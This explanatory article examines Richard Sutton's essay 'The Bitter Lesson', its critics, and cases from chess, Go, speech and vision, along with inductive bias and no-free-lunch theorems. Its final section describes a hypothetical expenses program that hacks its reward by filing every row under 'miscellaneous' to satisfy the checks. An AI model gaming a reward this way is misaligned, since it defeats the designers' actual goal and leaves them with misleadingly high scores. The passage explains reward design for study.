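# The bitter lesson: arguments about scale, data and general learning in AI

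## What Sutton's essay claims

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence research, general methods that can use ever more computation end up beating methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton (2019) drew the claim from some seventy years of AI research, and called it bitter because the winning methods were not the ones most researchers had wanted to win. Some people now cite the essay as a reason to keep making large language models (the systems behind chatbots) bigger, while others cite it as a reason to expect something else to overtake them.

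Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn, without being shown the right action. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave him and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, the 2024 Turing Award for that work. He teaches at the University of Alberta, and he was also a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind when he wrote the essay. The methods he recommends therefore include his own speciality. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel after the award, he acknowledged that he had always been rooting for simple, basic principles.

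### Built-in knowledge, search and learning

Suppose a firm keeps its expenses in a spreadsheet. The columns are date, payee, amount and category. A bookkeeper has filled in the category for 5,000 rows, and the firm wants a program to fill in the rest.

A programmer could interview the bookkeeper and write down her rules, such as that a railway company means travel and a stationer means office supplies. Knowledge that designers put into a system this way is called built-in knowledge. The program could instead search, which means generating candidates and testing them. It might assemble thousands of small sets of rules, try each on the 5,000 finished rows, and keep the set that gets the most rows right. Or it could learn by guessing a category, comparing the guess with the bookkeeper's entry, and adjusting itself to do better on the next row.

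Search and learning overlap, and Sutton groups them together because both can use very large amounts of compute, the calculation used to train or run a system. A faster computer lets a program test more candidates or train a larger learner on more rows of data, but it does not improve a bookkeeper's hand-written rules. A general method here means a procedure that works across many problems and improves as compute grows.

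### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, for example, a fixed budget buys twice as much computation at the end of a two-year project and 32 times as much after ten years. Within a single project, the available computation looks roughly constant, so building in knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Sutton thinks most AI researchers have worked as if it would stay constant, although massively more becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

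He then makes four historical observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying to the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau, and it even inhibits further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation by search and learning.

Sutton supports his claim with a paragraph or two each on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which he presents as some of the most prominent examples. He does not count how often the pattern held or look for fields where it failed.

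Sutton gives three reasons why knowledge that helps today can do harm later. He grants that using knowledge and using compute "need not run counter to each other", but thinks they usually do. A researcher who works on one has less time for the other, and people become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. The third reason is technical. Built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it less able to exploit general methods. For example, if the programmer has sorted every payee into one of forty hand-made types, a learner that sees only the types can never discover anything from the names. The first two reasons are about people and budgets, and might well differ from one laboratory to the next.

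Sutton recommends that researchers prefer methods that keep improving even when compute becomes very plentiful. Search and learning are the two that seem to him to do so without limit. He also recommends that researchers stop looking for simple ways to describe the contents of minds, such as space, objects or symmetry, and build in only the methods that let a system find such things for itself. He wants systems that can discover as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered.

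These recommendations have different justifications. The case for preferring methods that scale would be much weaker if compute stopped getting cheaper. The rule against building in discoveries depends on a further premise, that the world is endlessly complex and no designer can write enough of it down. Whether that premise is true doesn't depend on the price of compute.

### Description, forecast and advice

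Later debate conflates three claims: that general methods have worked best in the past, that they will work best in future, and that researchers should therefore work on them. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

As a description, the lesson can be checked against history. Patel suggested to Sutton that hand-crafting works but scales much worse than compute, and Sutton agreed. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted the week after the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took Sutton to mean something cruder, that researchers should just use more computation and it always wins. Sutton ranked methods by how well they use compute; he did not claim that compute is enough whatever the method. But Brooks also argued that the celebrated successes all took a great deal of human ingenuity, which had merely moved into designing networks and labelling training data. That objection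 is relevant to the description, and how strong it is depends on what counts as built-in knowledge.

The forecast is harder to test. Sutton wrote that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Michael Nielsen, who commented on the essay as a self-described non-expert outsider, asked whether that meant in 5 years, 20 or 100. Without a date, the forecast can hardly be proved wrong, and it gives little guidance for the next decade.

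Sutton's argument also depends on the cost of computation continuing to fall. Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Nielsen also expected a slowdown, but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years, which would be only a slight slowdown. He was counting on specialised chips, three-dimensional manufacture and buyers' willingness to spend more, though he conceded that the last is not strictly a fall in unit cost.

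Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about one period of seventy years and need not apply to the next seventy. The remark deserves little weight, since he was dismissing a hypothetical question about AI research done by machines. Earlier in the same conversation, he had drawn on the lesson when he said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

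Many readers have taken the essay mainly as advice. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response published ten days after the essay, summarizes it as a call to stop putting human knowledge and human ways of thinking into AI systems. That advice does not follow from the essay's description, or even from its forecast, without an assumption about deadlines. If the firm needs its expenses sorted by Friday, the programmer should write down the bookkeeper's rules, since Sutton himself observes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Nielsen makes the same point about chess. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a program that taught itself the game would have lost badly in 1997 to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion that year using both massive search and a good deal of expert chess knowledge.

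The advice also assumes that building in human knowledge conflicts with making use of more compute. If a team could build knowledge in now and remove it later without difficulty, it would have no reason to avoid building it in. When Patel pressed him on this, Sutton replied that one can always start with human knowledge and then do the scalable things. He said that nothing makes this bad in principle, but that in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked in. He added that he was speculating about the reason. So the advice rests on a tendency that Sutton believes he has observed but does not claim to have explained. Nielsen concludes that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind and no substitute for trying things out, which seems about right for the advice, whatever one thinks of Sutton's account of the history.

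### Weak and strong methods

The dispute is much older than the essay. AI researchers used to call general procedures "weak methods" and knowledge-based ones "strong methods". The textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* defines weak methods as general structures, such as logic, that apply to a wide range of problems but contain no real knowledge of any of them. Strong methods depend on a great deal of knowledge about the specific problem.

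Bennett and Dietterich, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, show that moving from weak to strong methods makes a program more efficient but less flexible. They start with a program in two parts, a generator that proposes candidates and a test that recognises a solution. Opening a well-designed combination safe is the pure case, since nothing works except trying combinations. An equation can be solved the same way, with the generator producing whole numbers and the test substituting each one. Somebody who knows algebra can instead rearrange the equation so that the generator produces only the answer, which moves knowledge from the test into the generator. The program then wastes no effort, but it no longer works on a different equation, whereas before one only had to change the test.

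Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the quarrel over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980. By 1965 it was clear that the main AI programs shared one technique, heuristic search, which explores possible steps towards a solution and uses rules of thumb to decide which to try next. Some researchers came to think that intelligence lay instead in large amounts of specific expertise.

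In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) argued that general problem-solvers were too weak to support high performance, and that a system had to be rich in knowledge even if it was poor in methods. His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders with 55 if-then rules. His group got the rules from a specialist, using 100 chosen cases and under 50 hours of the specialist's time, and no medical textbook contained them. On 150 further cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted a match. PUFF illustrates Sutton's remark that built-in knowledge helps at first.

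PUFF combined strong and weak methods, though. Its engineers ran the rules with a general procedure for chaining rules together, which they obtained by removing the medical content from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases. Newell found the same mixture across the field. Knowledge-based programs repeatedly used heuristic search, except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge supplied. He considered the issue moot by 1980 because an intelligent system needed both kinds of method. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) goes further and suggests that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems.

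Sutton told Patel that the weak methods "have just totally won". He and Newell disagree less than this suggests, because Newell was describing what a working program contains, and a modern system that has learned from data contains an enormous amount of knowledge. Sutton was talking about where the knowledge comes from. Feigenbaum's engineers had to extract it from a specialist one rule at a time, whereas learning is a general method for acquiring it.

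### Networks, weights and training

Most of that learning now takes place in neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To categorize a row of the expenses sheet, the program first turns the row into numbers. It then multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, repeating these steps over many layers until it produces a probability for each category. Training compares those probabilities with the bookkeeper's entry and measures the error. The training procedure, called gradient descent, calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the network sorts expenses well without anyone having written a rule about railways.

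A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers usually train it in phases:

- **Pretraining** comes first and is by far the broadest. The model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which will include accounting manuals and arguments about spreadsheet formulas. Given a half-finished sheet, it can then continue it plausibly.
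- **Imitation of examples** uses a much smaller collection, in which people show how to respond to requests. A bookkeeper might record every step as she completes a few hundred sheets. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now of her work.
- **Reinforcement learning** supplies no worked answer. The model attempts a sheet many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the steps behind high scores more probable.

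The score can come from a program that checks the totals or from people's opinions of the result. ACM says ChatGPT was trained in two phases, the second of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback to capture what people expect of an answer.

Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed after training. If the firm pastes its list of categories into a request, the model can follow the list, an ability known as in-context learning. The list has no effect on the next request unless someone pastes it in again. Sutton explained to Patel that in continual learning, such information would go into the weights.

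A network can reach a low error on the 5,000 finished rows just by memorising them, in which case it will fail on the first unfamiliar payee. Generalisation is good performance on cases that differ from those in training. The usual check is to hold back some finished rows, train the network on the others and then test it on the rows it hasn't seen. This is a mild test because the held-back rows come from the same firm and bookkeeper, and another firm's accounts would be a harder one.

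Sutton uses the word "generalising" more strictly. He told Patel that if only one solution fits all the training problems, finding it does not count as generalising. A system generalises when several solutions fit and it finds one that also works elsewhere. Suppose that every café bill among the 5,000 rows is under £10, and that nothing else is. The rules "small amounts are meals" and "cafés are meals" then fit the data equally well, but they classify a £14 café bill differently. Any feature of a learner that leads it to one such solution rather than another is an inductive bias.

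Sutton holds that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that generalise well, and that researchers introduce that preference by altering their systems until something works. His evidence was that networks often lose old skills when they train on new material. That shows generalisation can be bad, but not that gradient descent never favours good generalisation. Patel answered that language models had advanced from simple sums to Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what such a model has already seen. A developer who has pretrained a model on much of the internet cannot be certain which problems it has not seen, unlike a firm that knows exactly which rows it held back from training.

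## The historical cases: chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton says that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on search and learning overtook methods built on human knowledge. The developers' own accounts mostly confirm this, but they also show that several of the winning systems contained a good deal of human knowledge, particularly when they first won.

### Chess

A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores each position it reaches using a formula called the evaluation function. A crude evaluation function adds up the values of the pieces, while a better one might also reward a well-protected king. A faster computer helps the program look ahead but doesn't improve the evaluation function.

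Sutton attributes Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 to "massive, deep search". His account fits both the design of the IBM machine and the earlier history of game programs. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, reports in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that the machine used 480 of them and examined about 200 million positions a second. Speed had been the original idea. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. Game programmers had relied for decades on search with a simple evaluation function, and programs that modelled human thinking had generally played badly.

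But Hsu came to doubt that speed would be enough. Deep Thought, the team's previous machine, played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in long matches, where a human opponent has time to find and exploit a program's weaknesses. Hsu therefore listed chip speed as "secondary" in the design of Deep Blue. His priority was to fit everything onto one chip, including every evaluation term in the chess books and others to address every known weakness of computer play. He also left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

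Deep Blue's evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, according to Nielsen, who draws on an overview by three of the machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu. Many of the features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier machines had lost. One feature concerned rooks, which are worth more on an open file, a column of the board with no pawn in the way. If a pawn was in the way but could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue still gave the rook about half the value of an open file. The builders considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. The match ended 3.5 to 2.5, so a different result in one game could have reversed it. Deep Blue also had an opening book, a collection of opening moves prepared in advance, and a second mechanism for choosing reasonable opening moves without the book.

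Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. Its victory is good evidence against the researchers who had hoped to succeed with little search. It is much weaker evidence against hand-built chess knowledge, because Deep Blue had so much of it and the match does not show how much search and knowledge each contributed. Learning also contributed little to Deep Blue, as Sutton acknowledges.

The hybrid design remained the strongest approach to computer chess for another twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the leading chess programs of that period as very similar to Deep Blue. Grandmasters supplied the features, and programmers carefully tuned the weight of each. The search used alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and many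 rules of thumb specific to chess. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, was a program of this kind.

### Go

This approach worked poorly in Go, where a typical position has around 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, note that alpha-beta search had not been effective in Go, despite producing superhuman play in chess, draughts and Othello. The best Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well. With help from components that had learned to predict experts' moves, these programs had reached strong amateur level.

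AlphaGo, built at DeepMind, added deep neural networks to this kind of search. Its policy network suggested moves and its value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind's researchers first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions held back from training, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

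The value network shows why self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, suits Sutton's argument. When the researchers trained the network on the human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on others. When they trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The supply of self-play games is limited by the available compute, not by how many games people have recorded.

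AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. AlphaGo still benefited from human play. A network trained only to imitate people was better at suggesting moves during the search than a stronger network trained to win. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

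DeepMind then removed human input step by step.

| Program | What people supplied about the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, 30 million positions from human games, some hand-designed features | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, and the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected | Superhuman at Go without human games |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Beat the leading programs at chess and shogi, and a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go |
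| MuZero (2019) | No rules for looking ahead; it learned its own model of each game | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go; best results on Atari video games |

AlphaZero replaced the hand-written evaluation function with one neural network, which starts with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an expected result, *v*. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore, and it returns improved move probabilities, *π*. Suppose the game ends with result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce

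(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term is small when the network predicted the result well. The second is small when its immediate guess at a move agrees with the choice that the search reached after a lot of calculation. A better network makes the search more accurate, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, while 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, or 20,000 processor-hours, which would take a single processor more than two years. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained system beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo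 Zero that had trained for three days, far less than the final version.

AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than its opponents did, in chess 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. It did far more calculation for each one, because running a neural network takes much longer than applying a hand-written formula. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which is the property Sutton recommends looking for. His phrase "massive, deep search" fits Deep Blue much better than AlphaZero, in which learning had replaced much of the search.

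AlphaZero still used the rules to work out the result of each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model (2019)* introduced MuZero, which learns to predict what matters for choosing moves and uses those predictions to look ahead. It could therefore also plan in video games without being given their rules. Like AlphaZero, it needed separate training for each game.

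The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero supports Sutton's argument better than his other game examples do. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of that change, because the designers made others too. For example, AlphaZero updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one beat it by a set margin. The comparisons do show that superhuman Go didn't require human games. AlphaGo relied on them for less than two years, far less time than chess programs relied on hand-written evaluation functions.

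### Speech

Sutton describes a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. He says that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's account of how the DARPA programme ended is misleading. The programme ran from 1971 to 1976, and the system that met its targets was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University. Harpy's builders wrote down how words sound and which sentences are allowed, and compiled this knowledge into one large network. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording. It combined a general search method with hand-written knowledge, much as Deep Blue did later, so it doesn't belong wholly to either of Sutton's sides.

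Like Harpy, a hidden Markov model treats speech as a path through a network of states. Each state has probabilities for the sounds it produces and for the state that follows it, and training estimates those probabilities from recordings. A laboratory can therefore improve the model with more recordings and more compute, whereas an expert would have to revise Harpy's phonetic rules. Statistical models came to dominate speech recognition in the years after Harpy, and deep learning later displaced many of them.

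Sutton is therefore right about the longer trend. He says that the change spread through language processing gradually over decades. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, recalls Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, joking that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. The joke conveys how the supporters of statistical methods felt about their success, but it is hardly a measurement. Sutton also says that deep learning relies "even less" on human knowledge, which implies that the earlier statistical systems still relied on some.

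### Vision

Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Later ones used hand-designed features such as SIFT, a method for finding and describing distinctive points in an image. A learning algorithm might then classify the image, but only from those features.

The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, give its top-5 error as 15.3%, more than ten percentage points better than earlier models. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is missing from a system's five best guesses. AlexNet learned its own features from the images. Yousefi and Collins credit its success to graphics processors, the design of the network, earlier research and ImageNet's huge collection of labelled pictures, so it needed human labelling as well as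 compute.

Sutton grants that modern vision networks kept "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, is an inductive bias. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, drops most of that bias. It cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on smaller datasets but better when trained on larger ones.

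The Vision Transformer is probably the clearest instance of Sutton's pattern. It did the same task as convolutional networks, which have more built-in structure and led until there was enough data to learn that structure. It also came after Sutton's essay, so he could not have chosen it to fit his argument. Nielsen had said that attempts to recognise images with very generic networks seemed like stunts and were well behind the best systems, though he added that he hadn't followed recent work. The Vision Transformer weakens that objection considerably, but a team with only a small dataset would still have done better with a convolutional network.

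### A survey of twenty years of vision research

Most discussion of the lesson relies on a few famous systems. Yousefi and Collins tried a more systematic approach, drawing about 200 papers at random from each year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) from 2005 to 2024. Three language models used each paper's title and abstract to score it from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the work favoured learning over engineering, search over hand-made rules of thumb, and methods that improve with more compute.

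Scores for learning and for scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not rise similarly. Papers with higher total scores also tended to collect more citations. In 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. The total score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) in 2015, but only 2% in 2019 and almost none in 2021. Yousefi and Collins write that the figure passed 15% in "some later years", but their results show this only for 2015.

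The search scores are hard to interpret. The instructions to the models counted gradient descent as a kind of search, which would give almost any neural network a high mark. In the sample output that Yousefi and Collins print, a model gives 8 out of 10 for search to the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its stated reason is that the transformer's attention mechanism "can be considered a form of search". No human expert checked the scores, and on one of the five questions the three models' scores barely agreed.

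A larger problem is that the survey measures what researchers worked on and cited, not how well general and hand-built methods performed. It is decent evidence that vision research moved in the direction Sutton describes, though researchers also cite work because it is fashionable. Testing the lesson itself would require choosing a set of problems before knowing the results, then recording which kind of method led on each one and for how long.

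### What four cases can support

Sutton picked his cases for their prominence, which is reasonable in a short essay, but the choice affects his argument. Nielsen points out that people don't use deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He says better algorithms based on human understanding have improved the factoring of large whole numbers far more than faster hardware has. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not AI problems defines AI as whatever human understanding handles badly, which would make the lesson true by definition. His warning is fair, but it doesn't undermine Sutton's own examples, because researchers regarded chess, speech and vision as AI problems long before anyone knew which methods would work best.

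Scientific problems in which researchers do use machine learning are harder for Sutton to explain. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but work once researchers build in the symmetries. Learning the symmetries from data seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This is only an exchange on social media, but the suggestion is plausible, because physicists can write down a symmetry in full, while people can't say exactly how they recognise faces and words.

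Two of the four cases are board games, where the rules determine the result and a program can generate practice games using only compute. Rogers argues that this ready supply of information makes games a poor guide to language.

The four cases are also not independent. All four fields benefited from the same fall in the price of computation, and methods developed in one were used in others. Silver and colleagues say they took AlphaGo's type of network from image recognition, where it had recently done very well, so its success in Go was partly a result of its success in vision. This evidence fits well with Sutton's offhand remark to Patel in 2025 that the lesson describes one period and need not hold for the next seventy years.

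A more serious difficulty for anyone using the lesson as a guide is that the winning general methods are easier to identify in hindsight. In 1997, a researcher who had drawn the right conclusion from Deep Blue might have backed alpha-beta search for Go, where it never worked. Self-play learning would have been a better choice in the end. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had used it to learn backgammon to the level of the world's best players. But when researchers applied similar learning to neural networks for Go, in work going back to 1994, they got only weak play on small boards.

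Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense merely a scaling up of TD-Gammon, though it also had an innovation in how it searched. That qualification matters because more compute alone would not have produced the innovation. Sutton also sets no date by which general methods should win, so it is easy to count any general method's success as evidence for the lesson and to explain away any failure as a lack of compute.

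Researchers who chose the right approach could still wait most of a career for it to succeed. Someone who refused to write chess evaluation functions by hand after Deep Blue would have waited twenty years for AlphaZero. The short-term advantage of built-in knowledge, which Sutton concedes, can therefore last much longer than a typical research project.

A dispute from 2026 shows how hard the choice is to make in advance, since both sides accept the same history but draw opposite conclusions about what to build next. Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, argued that systems trained directly to perceive and act would absorb much of his field, and he classed three-dimensional models of a scene among the hand-crafted representations the lesson warns against. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a laboratory at Brown University, accepts that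 the lesson has held in vision for some time, but argues that three-dimensional shape is a measurable property of the world, more like raw data than an invented grammar. It adds that some models for generating three-dimensional objects train on fewer than a million examples, while image generators use billions of pictures, though it concedes that this advantage needs more careful measurement.

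## What counts as built-in knowledge

The dispute over three-dimensional shape depends on what counts as built-in knowledge, a distinction Sutton relies on but never defines. According to *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, Sitzmann expects vision systems to give up even camera poses, the numbers that record where a camera is and which way it points. A critic could reply that a camera really does have a position. The lesson applies to camera poses only if they count as built-in knowledge. Designers can't avoid the question by building in nothing, because a learner with no assumptions cannot learn.

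### Every learner assumes something

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a learner's inductive biases, which lead it to one solution rather than another, as assumptions about the answer made before any observations. People rarely write these assumptions down for a neural network. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces them to the network's design, its starting weights, the training algorithm, when training stops and the measure of error, among other things. A programmer who has never thought about a subject therefore still gives the network some tendency to prefer one rule about it to another.

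A small example shows why a program needs some such tendency. Suppose the firm records three yes-or-no facts about each expense: whether the payee is a café, whether the amount is under £10, and whether the date is a weekday. That makes eight possible kinds of expense. The bookkeeper has marked six of them as "meal" or "not a meal", and the program must predict the other two. Those two can be marked in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets both answers right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. The average is one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

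This is a miniature version of the no-free-lunch theorem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) restates the general result that, averaged evenly over all possible problems, all learning algorithms perform equally well, as do all search algorithms. For learning, the theorem assumes that every way of assigning answers to cases is equally likely. It counts only performance on cases not in the training data, and it requires the error measure to meet some common technical conditions.

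The usual way to choose between learning methods is to test each one on held-back data and keep the best. Wolpert concludes that keeping the worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems. No scientist would do that, so scientists must share some assumption about which problems the world contains. Wolpert says that nobody has managed to formalise this assumption.

### Why the theorem does not refute Sutton

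The theorem might seem to rule out general methods altogether, since it implies that no method is better than another across all problems. But the average includes a vast number of problems that nobody will ever face. In simplified form, Wolpert shows that the expected performance of an algorithm *A* is

Σ *P*(*f*) · *s*(*A*, *f*)

where the sum runs over every possible problem *f*, *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting that problem, and *s*(*A*, *f*) is how well *A* does on it. The theorem results from making every *P*(*f*) equal. In that case a bookkeeper would be as likely to scatter café bills at random among forty categories as to put them together.

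Mathematicians have worked out more exactly when the result holds for search. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider a finite set of equally likely problems. All algorithms perform equally well on average across the set only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. A set that contained a smooth hill would also have to contain the same heights scattered at random. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people want to solve are unlikely to meet this condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result holds for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases.

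This doesn't establish that Sutton is right, either. Wolpert warns that an uneven spread of problems does not, by itself, show which algorithm to use. Sutton's argument also requires that the inductive biases of large learning systems suit a wide range of the problems people care about. That claim is empirical, and the historical cases are the main evidence for it. The theorem does rule out the slogan that designers should build in nothing, but Sutton doesn't say that, since he wants them to build in "meta-methods" for discovering things. His lesson therefore has to be about which assumptions designers make and how narrow those assumptions are.

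### What a convolution assumes

Numbers can illustrate the assumption built into a convolutional layer, a standard part of vision networks. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the layer has 16 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, plus one adjustable number that it adds to the result, so the layer has 16 × 28 = 448 adjustable numbers. It applies every filter at every pixel, treating anything beyond the edge as zero, and produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 outputs.

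A fully connected layer gives each output a separate weight for every input. To produce the same number of outputs from the same picture, it needs 3,072 × 16,384 weights and 16,384 added numbers.

| Layer | Adjustable numbers | What it assumes about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50,348,032 | Nothing about how the pixels are arranged |
| Local patches, separate weights at each position | 458,752 | Nearby pixels matter together |
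| Convolutional | 448 | Nearby pixels matter together, and the same patterns matter everywhere |

*The bitter lesson six years on* identifies the same two assumptions. Looking only at nearby pixels cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 110. Using the same filters everywhere cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions in the picture.

A fully connected layer could imitate the convolutional layer exactly by setting most of its weights to zero and making the others repeat. Convolution helps by removing tens of millions of dimensions from the space of possible weights, so the network needs fewer examples to find a good solution. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, a fully connected network would learn just as well, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage. Treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears can also be unhelpful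 in an ordinary picture. On a scanned form, a tick in the top box means something different from a tick in the bottom one, but the filters respond to both in the same way, so a later layer has to distinguish them.

### Hard cases

Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a domain, so one test is to move a system to another domain and see what people have to replace. Moving Deep Blue to Go would require replacing its 8,000 chess features, while gradient descent would need no change. Sutton also worries that built-in knowledge blocks better solutions, so another test is whether further training could override a piece of that knowledge if it were wrong. The forty hand-made types of payee fail this second test, because a learner that never sees the payees' names can't correct the types.

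Convolution is a mixed case. DeepMind could move it from photographs to Go boards, but it would make little sense in a spreadsheet, where a column has no special connection with the one beside it. Training cannot restore the connections that the layer leaves out. Sutton is not quite consistent about convolution. He counts convolutional networks as a success for his side but tells designers not to build in symmetries, and convolution builds one in by assuming that a cat is still a cat on the other side of the picture. The most sensible reading is that built-in knowledge is a matter of degree. Convolution assumes much less about images than SIFT does, and the Vision Transformer assumes even less.

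The rules of Go are knowledge about Go, and AlphaZero's designers supplied them. But the rules define the problem and contain no advice on how to win. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, they belong in the test that recognises a solution, not in the generator that proposes one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that specifying a model of how a world works generally takes far less information than specifying the calculation needed to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet a program can use them to generate as many practice games as its compute allows. Training cannot find better rules, because the rules are correct by definition. MuZero looked ahead without using the rules, but its practice games still ran on software that enforced them.

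A hand-chosen reward resembles the rules if it only records who won. If the designers of a chess program also rewarded it for capturing pieces, they would be building in a view about strategy, and the program might take a pawn and lose the game. Outside games, rules and views about strategy are harder to separate. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) observes that the rules of chess are airtight, so a program that finds a way to exploit them is just playing well. A company must first define good work and then find a way to measure it. If it rewards its expenses program for filling in every row and making the totals agree, the program could put everything under "miscellaneous". This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. The company would add a penalty for that, then another for the next trick, and after twenty penalties the reward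 would contain much of what a bookkeeper could have told the programmer at the start.

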